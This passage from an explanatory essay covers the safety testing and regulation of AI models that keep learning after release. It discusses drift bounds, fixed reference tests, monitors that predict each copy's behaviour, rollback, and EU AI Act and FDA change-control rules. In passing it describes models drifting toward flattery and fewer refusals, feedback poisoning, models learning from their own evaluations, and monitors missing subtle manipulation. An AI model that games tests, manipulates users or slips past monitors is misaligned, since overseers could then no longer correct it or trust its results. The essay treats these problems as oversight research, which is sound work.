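Gradual change is easy to miss if the company compares each version only with the one before. Suppose the approved version refuses 95% of harmful requests, and each update lowers that figure by 0.02 percentage points. Comparing two versions on 1,000 requests has a margin of error of about two points, too large to detect the drop from a single update. After 100 updates, or three weeks, the refusal rate would have fallen by two points, and after a year by 35. A fixed reference test, which compares every version with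 the one staff originally approved, would reveal the decline within weeks.

A fixed set of test questions can become less reliable with repeated use. If the company keeps releasing whichever versions pass, it gradually selects for models that do well on those particular questions. Barez also warns that a model that never stops learning may learn from the evaluation itself. The company can switch off learning during tests, keep the test conversations out of its training data, and add new questions alongside the fixed ones.

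Barez suggests drift bounds, which would require a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of the version that evaluators examined. A model that drifted too far would need a new evaluation. It is hard to choose how to measure that distance. A limit on average behaviour would be unlikely to catch a model that changed its answers completely for one user in 10,000. A limit on how far the weights move would be unreliable too, since a single training step was enough to change how Bakman and colleagues' fragile models behaved. Drift bounds would catch broad changes, so exceeding them would be a reasonable trigger for more testing, but staying within them would not show that a model was safe.

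Barez also proposes looking inside the model. If researchers knew which internal features make a model refuse harmful requests, they could check after every update that those features still worked, and perhaps catch a problem before the model's behaviour changed. This would also address the weakness of black-box tests. Barez acknowledges that the tools do not exist yet, because current methods describe a model that does not change.

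Staged release, in which a small share of users gets the new version first, can reveal problems that testers didn't anticipate, but only once those problems appear. A crash appears within minutes, while a growing dependence on flattery might take weeks. By then, a five-hour loop would have produced dozens of newer versions. The LessWrong post describes a company letting a model learn continuously in-house and releasing frozen snapshots only as often as it can test them thoroughly. The public would get improvements later, but each snapshot would have its own test report.

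### When every user has a different model

Testing every version becomes impractical if each person's copy learns separately. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, points out that there would then be at least as many models as users. If a million people each had a copy that updated once a day, and a basic safety test took ten minutes, the company would need about 7,000 machines running around the clock to test every update.

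Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose testing how a system develops instead of testing every state it reaches. Before release, evaluators would run many copies through long simulated histories. Some copies would interact with ordinary users, some would face attackers, and some would choose their own tasks. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause the learning and measure what each copy could do and how it tended to behave. These measurements would show how often ordinary use makes a copy behave badly and how much effort an attacker needs to cause bad behavior.

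The company could also use the same records to train a monitor, a separate program that predicts how a deployed copy will behave later from its current state and likely next interactions. If the monitor predicted trouble, or could no longer make a confident prediction, the company could pause that copy's learning or return it to an earlier state.

Forecasts like this could fail for the same reason that long-range weather forecasts do. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow until prediction is impossible, so two copies with almost identical histories might end up behaving very differently. A learning system might also settle into any of several stable patterns of behaviour, and the simulations might never reach the dangerous one. Evaluators can show that a system is chaotic by finding one pair of copies that diverge, but they can't rule chaos out by testing more copies. Pacchiardi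 and colleagues don't know how common these problems are. They want evaluators to find out using today's systems, which already learn within a conversation or through stored memory, and they want developers to choose learning methods that are easier to predict.

An assistant's memory is hard to test in advance, even if its weights never change. According to the LessWrong post, that memory may eventually hold months of connected events, in which one decision led to the next, and evaluators would struggle to invent such a history before release. Monitoring individual copies continuously after release is another option, but, as Wilf-Townsend observes, it could intrude on users' privacy.

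### Are small, frequent updates safer?

Advocates of fast learning can reply that rare updates have serious faults of their own. A large release combines months of changes, and when it goes wrong, it can be hard to tell which change was responsible, as with OpenAI's GPT-4o update. If a five-hour update fails, staff have only a few hours of data to search, and users lose almost nothing when staff restore the previous version. The LessWrong post, although mostly about risks, lists quicker correction among the possible benefits. When a model misjudges a new kind of situation, its developer could retrain it promptly instead of patching its instructions. But the post adds that a method that teaches skills well may not teach good behaviour equally well.

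This reply is convincing for faults that show up quickly, such as Composer's habit of asking too many questions. Frequent updates also give developers regular practice with the release process, so a rollback is routine.

Rollback is a less convincing safeguard against faults that take time to appear. Suppose a company discovers a problem 30 days after the update that caused it. If the model is updated every five hours, there have been 144 versions since then. Going back to the last good version discards everything useful the model has learned in the past month, while going back only one version leaves the fault in place. If the fault built up gradually across all 144 updates, there may be no single version that caused it.

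A company can therefore reverse fast updates easily only if it prepares by archiving past versions, recording which feedback went into each one, and regularly comparing the current model with a fixed reference. Barez also proposes an update log of this kind. The LessWrong post suggests that a model should not learn from an answer until a monitor has approved it. That would avoid some rollbacks, but the monitor would also have trouble detecting subtle manipulation, which the AI judges in earlier experiments missed.

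### Rules for systems that keep learning

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The Act calls these feedback loops. Providers must also take measures, where appropriate, against attempts to manipulate the training data, which would plausibly include feedback poisoning. It is less clear that the rule on feedback loops covers flattery. A model trained on votes from users it has pleased does influence its own future input, but a court or regulator would have to decide whether a flattering answer counts as "biased".

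Article 15 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the sensitive purposes in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. With some exceptions, a system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly. It is unclear whether months of learning from users would count as such a change.

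The Act also normally requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. Changes that a system makes by learning are exempt if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. In effect, the provider gets approval for a range of future versions.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar idea for medical devices. Its current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan sets out the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can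 make those changes without applying again (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024).

The maker of software that looks for skin cancer in photographs might plan to retrain it every three months on new images and release each version only if it misses no more cancers than the approved version did on a fixed set of test photographs. The plan would cover a change in the training images, but not using the software to diagnose eczema.

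The two systems differ most in who checks the plan. The FDA checks it itself, while under the EU Act, providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance. However, Article 15 of the Act specifically requires providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, whereas a change control plan is a general procedure that could cover any kind of update.

Neither set of rules covers an ordinary general-purpose chatbot. The FDA's plans are only for medical devices. Article 15 is in the EU Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline explains that general-purpose models, including OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, are in a separate chapter. A product built on one of those models could still come under Article 15 if its intended use is high-risk. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that the intended purpose and risk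 class of general-purpose systems can be hard to determine, and that anyone whose changes make a system high-risk may take on the provider's duties.

When a model changes in use, responsibility could fall on people who are poorly placed to carry it. Wilf-Townsend imagines an insurance agent whose everyday use gradually teaches a specialised tool to discriminate illegally against clients. The agent didn't intend the change and has no way to test for it, and the company that built the underlying model may never see it.

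A predetermined plan would also be harder to write for a chatbot than for a device with one purpose and a measurable right answer, because nobody can list every way that a million users might change a general assistant. A developer could write a plan for a narrower function, such as how often a coding assistant shows suggestions. The plan could specify the data the assistant will learn from, the tests each version must pass and the result that would stop the updates.
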